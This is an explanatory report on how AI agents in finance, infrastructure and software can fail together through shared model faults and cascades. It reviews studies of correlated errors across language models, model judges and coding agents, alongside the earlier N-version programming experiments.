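# Correlated failures of AI agents in finance, infrastructure and software

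## What it takes for many AI agents to fail at once

Failures of AI agents are correlated when several agents fail together more often than they would if each failed independently. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human approval of each step. Companies have begun to use agents for real work in software, customer service and finance, and most of these agents run on models from a few suppliers. One defect might therefore make many of them fail on the same day, or one agent's mistake might spread through the firms that rely on its output. Whether such an accident could become a catastrophe, with agents no more capable than today's, depends mostly on how firms use the agents, what the agents have in common and who checks their work.

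### The parts of an agent

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a lamp arrived broken. The shop's agent reads the message, finds the order, refunds the customer, books a courier and orders a new lamp from the wholesaler. The agent's language model is a foundation model, a large trained model that many different products and agents run on. The shop did not train the model but pays a provider, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that supplies foundation models to others. The harness is the software that turns the model into an agent by giving it tools (here the order database and the payment system), memory and instructions. A separate company often sells the harness.

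If the software only drafted replies for an employee to send, it would be an adviser, and a bad draft would waste a minute of the employee's time. When the software issues refunds itself, the money from a bad refund has left the bank account before an employee can review it.

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) turned this distinction into four tests and found 30 widely used products that passed them at the end of 2025. Each product had to work with little oversight, pursue a broad goal by making at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and freedom to choose its tools, and adapt to related tasks. In six of the 30, an event such as a new email can start a deployed agent, which then completes the task without human involvement.

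### How many firms use agents, and whose

Common adoption figures combine agents that act with software that advises, and they vary widely even for AI in general. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper that draws on a nationally representative US Census Bureau survey, 18% of American firms used AI in a business function around the turn of 2026, and firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32%, because large firms use AI more. The consultancy McKinsey got a figure of nearly nine in ten from a survey of 1,719 people in mid-2026. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) explains much of the gap by noting that McKinsey asked individuals about their organisations, and that 36% of them worked at organisations with revenue above $1 billion. For agents in particular, Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey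 from the summer of 2025 in which 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting, which can fall well short of regular use. The safest reading is that about a fifth of American firms use AI in their operations and that a smaller share, of unknown size, let it act.

A second source of evidence is payment records from Ramp, a US company that issues corporate cards. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) uses them to look for agents that work round the clock. If such agents did a growing share of the work, weekend use should rise. Instead, Sunday's share of the week's tokens (the units of text in which providers meter use) fell from 9.8% in late 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as Sunday's share of card transactions. Stevens concludes that employees still start and supervise most AI use. This is good evidence against the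 idea of software factories that run nonstop, but weaker evidence against unattended agents in general, since an agent that answers customers or processes invoices would also be less active when customers and suppliers are.

The spending is also concentrated in a few companies. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue, and that these are largely venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee in October 2026, while the top 1% spent a median of $10,200. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department, and customer support for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June.

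Few providers serve these firms, however many there are. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues indexed depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Kharazian found that 56.8% of Ramp's customers paid for some AI product in October 2026, with 44.8% paying Anthropic, 40.6% paying OpenAI and 6.3% paying SpaceXAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of customers paid for any AI product, so at least 28.6% of customers, or half of those paying for AI, must have paid both. Early in 2026, Kharazian put the overlap at 16% in *Anthropic's breakout month*, double the figure a year before.

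Larger companies show the same pattern. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, polled 100 executives of companies with revenue of at least $500 million. Of these companies, 78% had OpenAI models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI, but Anthropic is gaining fast*. Andreessen Horowitz's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race* adds a separate panel of about 1,000 companies, with OpenAI near 85% and Anthropic near 55%. British finance was less concentrated when the Bank of England last surveyed it. In the bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the top three model providers made up 44% of all those that firms named, and the top three cloud providers made up 73%.

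A firm with two providers is safer only if one can stand in for the other. Kharazian attributes the overlap partly to engineers preferring one model and the sales team another. A company split this way is exposed to the faults of both providers, though it is less likely to lose everything at once.

### Shared faults and cascades

A small error can become a large failure in two ways. The first is a shared fault, which is one defect or dependency present in many systems that can make them fail together. Suppose the provider of the lamp shop's model updates it overnight, and the new version misreads the way some countries write dates. In the morning, the agents of thousands of shops start to refuse valid returns, even if the shops have no dealings with one another. Financial firms already worry about this kind of exposure. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026)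 record a discussion of how little control firms may have over changes that outside vendors make, often at short notice. A shared fault could also be in a popular harness, a software library or a cloud service.

A cascade is a sequence in which the failure of one system causes the failure of the next. For example, suppose a shop's agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 10. The wholesaler's agent accepts the order, runs down its stock and places a rush order with the factory, whose agent cancels other customers' orders to make room. Every agent after the first did its job correctly on the data it received. The size of a cascade depends on m, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If m is below 1, a single failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − m) failures in all, including itself. That is two failures when m is 0.5 and ten when m is 0.9. Once m reaches 1, the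 total has no limit, and only the size of the population or someone's intervention can stop the cascade.

The routes reinforce each other. A shared fault starts many cascades on the same day. With m at 0.5, 300 initial failures would become about 600 in a large enough population. Agents with a common weakness may also pass errors on more readily, which would raise m. If the wholesaler's agent runs on the same model as the shop's, a misreading that gets past one is more likely to get past the other.

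### The arithmetic of failing together

If 1,000 firms each use an AI agent with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and the failures are independent, about 10 of the agents will fail in an average year, with a standard deviation of about 3. The probability that 100 or more will fail in the same year is roughly 1 in 10^64.

If each firm's risk stays at 1% but half of it comes from a fault that all the firms share, then each year there is a 0.5% chance that all 1,000 fail together, and each firm also has a 0.5% risk of failing on its own. The long-run average is still 10 failures a year, but all the firms fail together about once in 200 years, and only about five fail in each of the other years. Ordinary years therefore look twice as safe as they did when the failures were independent. Someone who watched these firms for twenty years would have a 90% chance of never seeing the shared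 fault, which accounts for half the risk, so a good record over a few years is weak evidence about shared faults.

How much independence do the 1,000 firms still have between them? The variance of an average gives an answer. If n systems each vary with variance s² and any two of them have an average correlation of r, the variance of their mean is (s²/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). For k fully independent systems it is s²/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives the effective number of independent decision-makers:

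k = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

For any positive r, k approaches 1/r as n grows, because the 1 in the denominator and the difference between n and n − 1 become negligible. k can never exceed 1/r, because that would require nr to be greater than 1 + (n − 1)r, and so r to be greater than 1.

| Average correlation r | 10 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents | Ceiling, 1/r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
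| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 1.998 | 2 |

In the example with the shared fault, the correlation between any two firms' failures is almost exactly 0.5, so the share of the 1,000 firms that fail varies as much as it would with only two independent firms. Spreading the firms evenly over three providers, each with its own 0.5% fault, raises that equivalent number of independent firms to about six. A third of the firms would then fail together about once in 67 years, and all three faults would occur in the same year about once in 8 million years. The actual gain is smaller, because models from different providers make the same mistakes more often than they would by chance.

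The effective number summarises variance and can hide a rare disaster. If the shared fault made up only a hundredth of each firm's 1% annual risk, the correlation would be about 0.01 and the effective number above 90, but all 1,000 firms would still fail together once in 10,000 years on average.

### From operating systems to agents

The argument is older than AI agents. It centres on monoculture, a farming term for growing a single crop, used here for a population of systems that run on the same or very similar components. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied it to Microsoft Windows, which then made up 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States. The report distinguished redundancy from diversity. Redundancy, such as a backup generator or a second database, protects against random faults, but it "has little ability to protect against cascade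 failure", since more machines with the same flaw are no help if an attack can reach them all. To protect against cascades, the report recommended diversity, meaning more than one kind of computer and more than one operating system. Its examples were the worms Nimda and Slammer, which combined a shared fault with a cascade and spread so fast because the machines they attacked were so similar. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which published the report, had opposed Microsoft in antitrust proceedings, and the policy advice reflects that dispute, but the distinction between redundancy and diversity does not depend on it.

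Geer's 2005 *monoculture on the back of the envelope* credits the term "monoculture" to the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and calculates how small a risk on each machine can endanger a whole company. Suppose a company has 5,000 computers and any infection that gets into one spreads to all of them. If each computer has probability x of letting the infection in, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − x)^5,000, which passes 50% once x reaches about 1 in 7,200. Geer also notes that a firm may embrace monoculture because identical machines allow consistent risk management, with one set of rules and one repair for everything. Similarly, for agents, Staufer and colleagues point out that evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models.

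The evidence from computer worms comes from deliberate attacks, so it overstates how often accidents of the same size should occur. An attacker searches for a flaw that many systems share, while an accident has to hit it by chance. An attack matters to a study of accidents only when it triggers a fault that many agents share, and firms that nobody targeted fail along with the target.

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) extended the argument from computers to decisions and showed that uniformity can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can use its own human evaluator or an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately, but every firm that uses the algorithm gets the same ranking, including its errors. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked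 candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas an independent evaluator would have made a fresh judgement of who was best. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions that common models of noisy ranking meet, there is always an algorithm more accurate than the human evaluators that each firm does best to use, whatever the other does, even though their combined hires would be better if both used human evaluators.

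*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon, the 2021 author) extends the model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that the loss is limited, because firms that each pursue their own interest still obtain at least half of the best total they could have reached together. This is reassuring about average quality, but much less so about the rare bad year. The proof assumes that advice is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one, and the paper also shows that the loss has no bound if that assumption can fail without restriction. A serious shared fault may well violate it. The incentive in the 2021 paper is what carries over to agents: a firm that picks the best available model has no reason to consider the harm its choice adds for everyone else.

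Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) described both routes for AI agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, calling them "error propagation" and "homogeneity and correlated failures". They argued that many agents would probably come to run on a few similar models, because few companies can afford to train a leading one. The products that Staufer and colleagues indexed a year later support this prediction. To illustrate how errors build up, Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards, repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. The share of factual questions that the model could answer correctly from the text fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. They also noted that a system can work as intended when tested alone and still contribute to serious harm in a network.

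### Five conditions

For an accident with ordinary agents to become a catastrophe, wherever one draws that line, five things have to be true together.

1. Wide use: many organisations let agents act, without approval of each step, on matters of consequence.
2. Shared faults: the agents have a model, harness, library or service in common, or err alike for some other reason, so that one defect can make them fail together.
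3. Errors not caught in time: neither people nor other software stop the wrong actions before they take effect.
4. Coupling between systems: organisations depend on one another closely enough for a failure in one to cause failures in others.
5. Recovery slower than the damage: the harm grows faster than people can stop the agents, undo what they did and go back to another way of working.

The accident stays smaller if any one of these conditions is missing. Without shared faults, about 10 of the 1,000 firms fail each year. If the firms are loosely coupled, a fault may badly disrupt 1,000 lamp shops for a morning while their suppliers and banks keep operating. If recovery is quick, the result is a brief outage.

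Many firms have one model review another's work, but this check fails when both models miss the same errors. According to the Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, the reviewer then agrees with high confidence, which looks like confirmation to a human supervisor. In the formula above, a second agent whose errors correlate fully with the first's adds nothing to the effective number. Weak controls can also hinder recovery. Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of their 30 agents, but none for four that run autonomously. On some business platforms, the only choice is to stop every agent or withdraw the deployment.

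None of the five conditions requires a more capable model. Use can spread because the same abilities get cheaper, and Kharazian found that the average price per million tokens fell 21% in one month in the autumn of 2026. Which faults agents share depends on what firms buy. Whether anyone catches an error depends on staffing and the design of the harness. Coupling depends on contracts and networks, and recovery depends on whether a firm has kept people who can do the work by hand. Better models would help by failing less often, though firms might respond by checking them less. But the formula for the effective number has no separate term for reliability. If the agents in the example became ten times as reliable and half of the remaining risk were still shared, the effective number would still be about two, although all 1,000 firms would fail together once in 2,000 years instead of once in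 200.

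## A test of whether 350 language models make the same mistakes

Using models from two providers protects a firm only if the models make different mistakes. Providers publish little about how they train their models, so the practical test is to give many models the same questions and compare their wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues did this with more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They found that models from different companies share many errors, and that when two models are both wrong, accurate models are more likely than weak ones to give the same wrong answer. Accurate models also make fewer errors, so the second finding does not necessarily mean that they fail together more often.

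### How often two models give the same wrong answer

Two of the three datasets came from public leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests. The leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face covers models that anyone can download, and supplied 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions. Stanford University's HELM, which includes commercial models, supplied 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. Both use multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law, history and computer science. For the third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well each of 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison. The newest models in the study date from late 2024, when GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 were current.

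Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. Counting all matching answers would have been misleading, because two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions. HELM's questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have ten options, so the chance rate there was 13%, and the average pair matched 42% of the time. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM matched more often than chance would predict.

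The résumé ratings have no right answer, so Kim and colleagues subtracted the human rating from each model's rating and correlated the differences between models. For typical models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

Some pairs of models gave the same wrong answer almost every time both were wrong. Two Llama models that share a language model did so 97% of the time, as one would expect. But Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, did so 99.87% of the time, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A firm that kept one as a backup for the other would have had almost no protection against these errors, and could not have known this from the suppliers' names.

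### What predicts a shared error

Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which features of a pair go with a higher match rate. Coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. Sharing an architecture, the basic design of the network, added 7.6 points on Hugging Face, where many entries are modified versions of a few base models. Such pairs raise the average, but typical pairs that shared neither company nor architecture still matched about 40% of the time, three times the chance rate.

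Pairs of more accurate models also had higher match rates, especially on HELM. For two models from different companies, the HELM regression implies a match rate of 52% if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average and 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. On Hugging Face, the corresponding rates are 39% and 45%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Their score is (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement), where the models' accuracies determine the chance agreement. For example, two models that are right 90% of the time on four-option questions would agree by chance on 81.3% of them (0.9² plus 0.1²/3). If they agree on 90%, the score is 0.46. The full version also uses the probability that each model gives to every option. Goel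 and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy but only slightly with question difficulty, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

The agreement between the two studies is weaker support than it looks, because Goel and colleagues drew their 130 models, of the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 generation, from the same Hugging Face leaderboard. They added a second set of questions, but their study is more a check on the method than a test on a fresh sample of models.

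More recent evidence comes from Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. Their 38 models came from 20 providers and ranged from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.6. They wanted to know whether the way two models write can predict which errors they share. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compressed pairs of responses separately and joined together. If C(x) is the compressed length of response x, and xy is the two responses joined, the distance between them is

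[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))]/max(C(x), C(y))

Two responses that share a lot of structure compress well together, so the distance between them is small. Tieman and Markou repeated the calculation with the bytes of each response shuffled, and removed the part of the distance that length and the mix of characters could explain.

Across ten sets of test questions, pairs of models that were further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, even after controls for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The average partial correlation was a modest −0.22, but it was negative on all ten sets. When Tieman and Markou used the measure to pick groups of five models, the groups' majority votes gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, against 12.7 for equally capable groups. A buyer can therefore select for diversity, but doing so removed only about a tenth of the wrong answers in this test. Tieman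 and Markou suggest that the gain is small partly because the available models differ so little.

### Model judges and simulated employers

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues tested this situation by using one model, the judge, as the answer key for marking the others. Each judge tended to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong.

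Goel and colleagues gave nine judge models a more realistic task, marking free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the two models scored 41% and 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions. The bias extended beyond related models. Among models of equal accuracy, every judge gave higher marks to those whose answers resembled its own, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Choosing a reviewer from another company is therefore not enough to avoid the bias if the two models tend to give similar answers.

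Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market in which 20 firms ranked the same applicants for the same kind of job, and each interviewed the top quarter of its list. If the rankings were random and independent, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When the firms used different language models, about 20% got none. Five or six firms with random, independent rankings would shut out the same share, since 0.75^5.6 is about 20%.

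Random rankings are a harsh comparison, however, because every firm should reject a résumé that suits the job badly, and competent human recruiters would also reject many of the same people. The simulation shows that a second or third application helps much less than it seems to, but not how many of the excluded 20% deserved an interview.

In a second simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Among firms in markets that used language models, those that each used one of the latest models from five companies hired the best applicants. These models' errors were more correlated than those of a random mix, but their greater accuracy outweighed this. Firms did worst when they all used the same model, because the gain in accuracy no longer made up for the lost diversity.

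### Forecasts of real events

Many business decisions depend on events that have not happened yet, unlike exam questions, which have known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that were settled between 2019 and 2025. The error on each question is the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models. By the formula for the effective number of independent decision-makers, an average correlation of 0.77 makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. All three overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points.

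Part of this correlation would exist without any shared bias, because everyone who forecasts a question faces the same outcome. Two forecasters who answer "about 50%" to everything, with small, independent random variations, have almost perfectly correlated errors. Spiro compares the figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but those come from earlier research on other questions. The human crowd on Metaculus is a better comparison. Its mean squared error was 0.084, about half that of the best model, so much of what the models got wrong was predictable. However, the crowd could update its forecasts as news arrived, while the models saw only the question and its background.

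Spiro also looked for signs that people had begun to copy the models' errors. After adjusting for movement towards the truth, Spiro found no detectable shift in human forecasts towards the models' answers on 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. This is weak evidence that people were not copying the errors, because the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, and other users may defer to a model more readily.

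### How joint failures can fall while correlation rises

The match rate in Kim and colleagues' study covers only questions that both models got wrong, and does not show how many such questions there are. For that one needs each model's error rate as well. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both are wrong is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

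The table applies this to three invented pairs of models, each more accurate and more correlated than the last.

| Error rate of each model | Correlation of errors | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | Share of one model's errors that the other also makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.3 | 15.3% | 9% | 51% |
| 10% | 0.6 | 6.4% | 1% | 64% |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.6% | 0.04% | 80% |

Joint failures fall by nine-tenths from the first pair to the last, although the correlation more than doubles. Two models cannot both be wrong more often than the better one is wrong, so even with perfectly correlated errors, the second pair would fail together only 10% of the time, less than the first pair does. Identical wrong answers would also become less common, falling from 8% to 4.7% of all questions if the match rates were 52% for the first pair and 74% for the second, as on HELM.

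A rising correlation still does harm in two ways, even as failures become rarer. Multiplying the two models' error rates underestimates the risk of joint failure by a factor of 1.7 for the first pair and 40 for the last. A second model also becomes less useful as a check, since it avoids 49% of the other model's errors in the first pair but only 20% in the last.

A figure in Kim and colleagues' appendix comes closer to measuring the value of a second opinion. Among questions that at least one of two typical models got wrong, the two gave the same wrong answer about 24% of the time on both leaderboards. In the remaining cases their answers differed, so comparing them would have revealed a problem, though not which model, if either, was right.

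Experiments also show that joint errors depend on both accuracy and independence. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs drawn from 15 downloadable models judge whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted barely changed, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another classifier it rose slightly. Reading the verdicts from internal activity instead of the models' text helped more, cutting joint errors from 13.3% to 9.1%, almost entirely by raising accuracy.

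With more than two models, pairwise figures may not show how often every model fails together, which is the most serious case. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time and no two have correlated errors. The pairwise figures would be the same whether all three were wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and tests 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%.

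*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar excess in a group of nine models that included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective number of votes of 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would be expected to produce less than one such item. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

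### Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and tempting options

If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will give the true answer and be marked as making the same error. This alone could produce the link between accuracy and agreement. Suppose 2% of the official answers to four-option questions are wrong, and the models are otherwise independent and choose at random among the wrong options when they err. Two models with a true error rate of 30% would then give the same answer on 38% of the questions that both are marked wrong on. For two models with a true error rate of 10%, the figure would be 68%, because better models make fewer real errors and so the faulty questions account for a larger share of the errors recorded against them.

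Such faults matter even more on questions that every model gets wrong. If a few of Chen's 17 problems had wrong answer keys, or if the automatic marking failed to recognise the form of some right answers, the 5.2% would change noticeably. Kohli's reference answers were the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the items were those people disagreed on most, so some of the recorded errors are defensible readings.

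Wrong answer keys cannot explain all of the correlation, however. Gorbett and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.28 between models' text answers on a carefully checked set of simple facts, slightly above the 0.24 on their noisiest set. They also devised a test that needs no answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72, they share an error whichever claim is true. On three sets of questions, such contradictions proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims two models both accepted were false. According to the answer keys, the actual share was 8% to 37%.

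Leaked questions distort the results differently. A model that saw a question and its answer in training will probably get it right, which makes the model look more accurate than it is but excludes the question from a match rate that counts only questions both models got wrong. Leakage was especially likely in Spiro's forecasting questions, because some had been settled years before the models made their forecasts. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were right and nearly certain. Without them, the average correlation was 0.78, almost the same as before. Leakage therefore does not seem to explain the correlation, although the filter also removes easy questions and misses those that leaked to only one or two models.

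Gaps in training data can also cause real shared errors. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that models trained on the same dataset can all fail on a rare kind of case missing from it, even if their overall accuracy is high. If that kind of case makes up one in 10,000 examples, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Training more models on the same sample does not help, but a sample five times as large lowers the chance to 0.7%.

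Models may also choose the same wrong answers because examiners write some wrong options to be tempting. If models that err on a question choose its three wrong options with probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, two of them will match 54% of the time even if they choose independently. This would explain most of the gap between HELM's chance rate of 33% and the 60% that Kim and colleagues observed. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

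Some models also favour certain positions in the list of options, so *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) rejects a flat one-in-three baseline. This problem may be small in a broad sample. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) traced most of such an effect among 24 models to one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

Tieman and Markou allowed for tempting options by estimating, for each pair, how often the other 36 models chose the same wrong answer as one another. This correction is right for finding unusually similar pairs, but it removes too much for measuring the risk of many agents failing at once, because it counts an error that tempts every model as part of the baseline. Agents that all make such an error fail together whether or not their models have anything else in common.

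Models also fail together on questions without answer options. Chen gave a large group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without options. At least one model got each question right with options, but every model failed on 10 of the 79 without them. When dozens of models choose from a short list, at least one will usually guess the right answer, but open-ended questions have no such list to guess from. Most of an agent's work, such as writing a program or deciding on a trade, is also open-ended.

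## Programs by different coding agents that fail on the same inputs

Code is one of the few kinds of open-ended work in which researchers can measure shared failures precisely, because a computer can run a program on millions of inputs and count the errors. Their method comes from an older debate over N-version programming, the practice of running several separately written programs for one specification and taking the majority answer. The idea dates from 1978 and is borrowed from hardware engineers, who run three copies of a component so that the majority output is still correct if one copy breaks. It works for software only if the programs rarely fail on the same inputs.

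### Twenty-seven students and one specification

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system without discussing it with one another. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions (for example, whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them might have filtered out shared faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

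The programs were good. Six never failed, and the average program failed on about 700 inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. If failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post that compares the experiment with a recent repetition. Two inputs each caused eight programs to fail. One student's program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from the other university failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently, less than one shared failure would have been expected.

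Some of the shared mistakes came from incomplete reasoning. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times, including all 37 times that another failed. Knight and Leveson did not think that ambiguity in the specification had caused any of the shared faults they examined.

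Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, objected that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson argued in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA-led team had since tested 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one Avizienis favoured, and had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. The development process does seem to affect how often programs fail together. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which better training and a more stable specification led to far fewer coincident failures.

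### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

The students did not copy from each other, so why did their programs fail together? Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already given an explanation. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that programmers might write for a specification that would fail on input x. Two programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

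P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two separate failure rates, which is what independence predicts. The second is the variance of θ, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the result to programs from two different sources, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both sources. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one source tend to be easy for the other, in which case both fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

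Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each program fails on a random half of those, and that no program fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If their failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they fail together on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, which is 100 times as often. The correlation between their failures is about 0.5, even though no agent copied another's code.

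Whether voting helps depends on how many programs fail on the hard inputs. Throughout the table, 1% of inputs are hard, and failures are given per million inputs.

| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program | Vote of three, if independent | Vote of three, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 3 | 280 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 75 | 5,000 |
| 70% | 7,000 | 146 | 7,840 |

Voting doesn't help on inputs where each program has a 50% chance of failing. Above 50%, it makes failure more likely, and adding more programs raises the chance of a wrong majority further. Even when voting helps, it can take many more programs than it would if they failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 in 10,000 inputs, and the system must fail on no more than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen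 with a spread of difficulty across inputs that Eckhardt and Lee thought reasonable.

### The same experiment with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with agents in place of students. Each of 23 models, including versions of Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen, worked in one of five harnesses and wrote the program from the original specification once each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 random tests.

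On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, a better record than the students'. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. This comparison understates the dependence because one very faulty program failed 10,469 times, which raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. The 13 Pascal programs alone had 419 joint failures, when about 3 would be expected by chance.

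Most of the joint failures came from one geometry mistake. Three of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A program should find the smallest circle that contains the points. For two of these conditions, many of the programs instead computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three points. The two circles are the same for a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, but they can differ greatly for a long, flat triangle. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the allowed radius is 6, the faulty program reports that the points do not fit.

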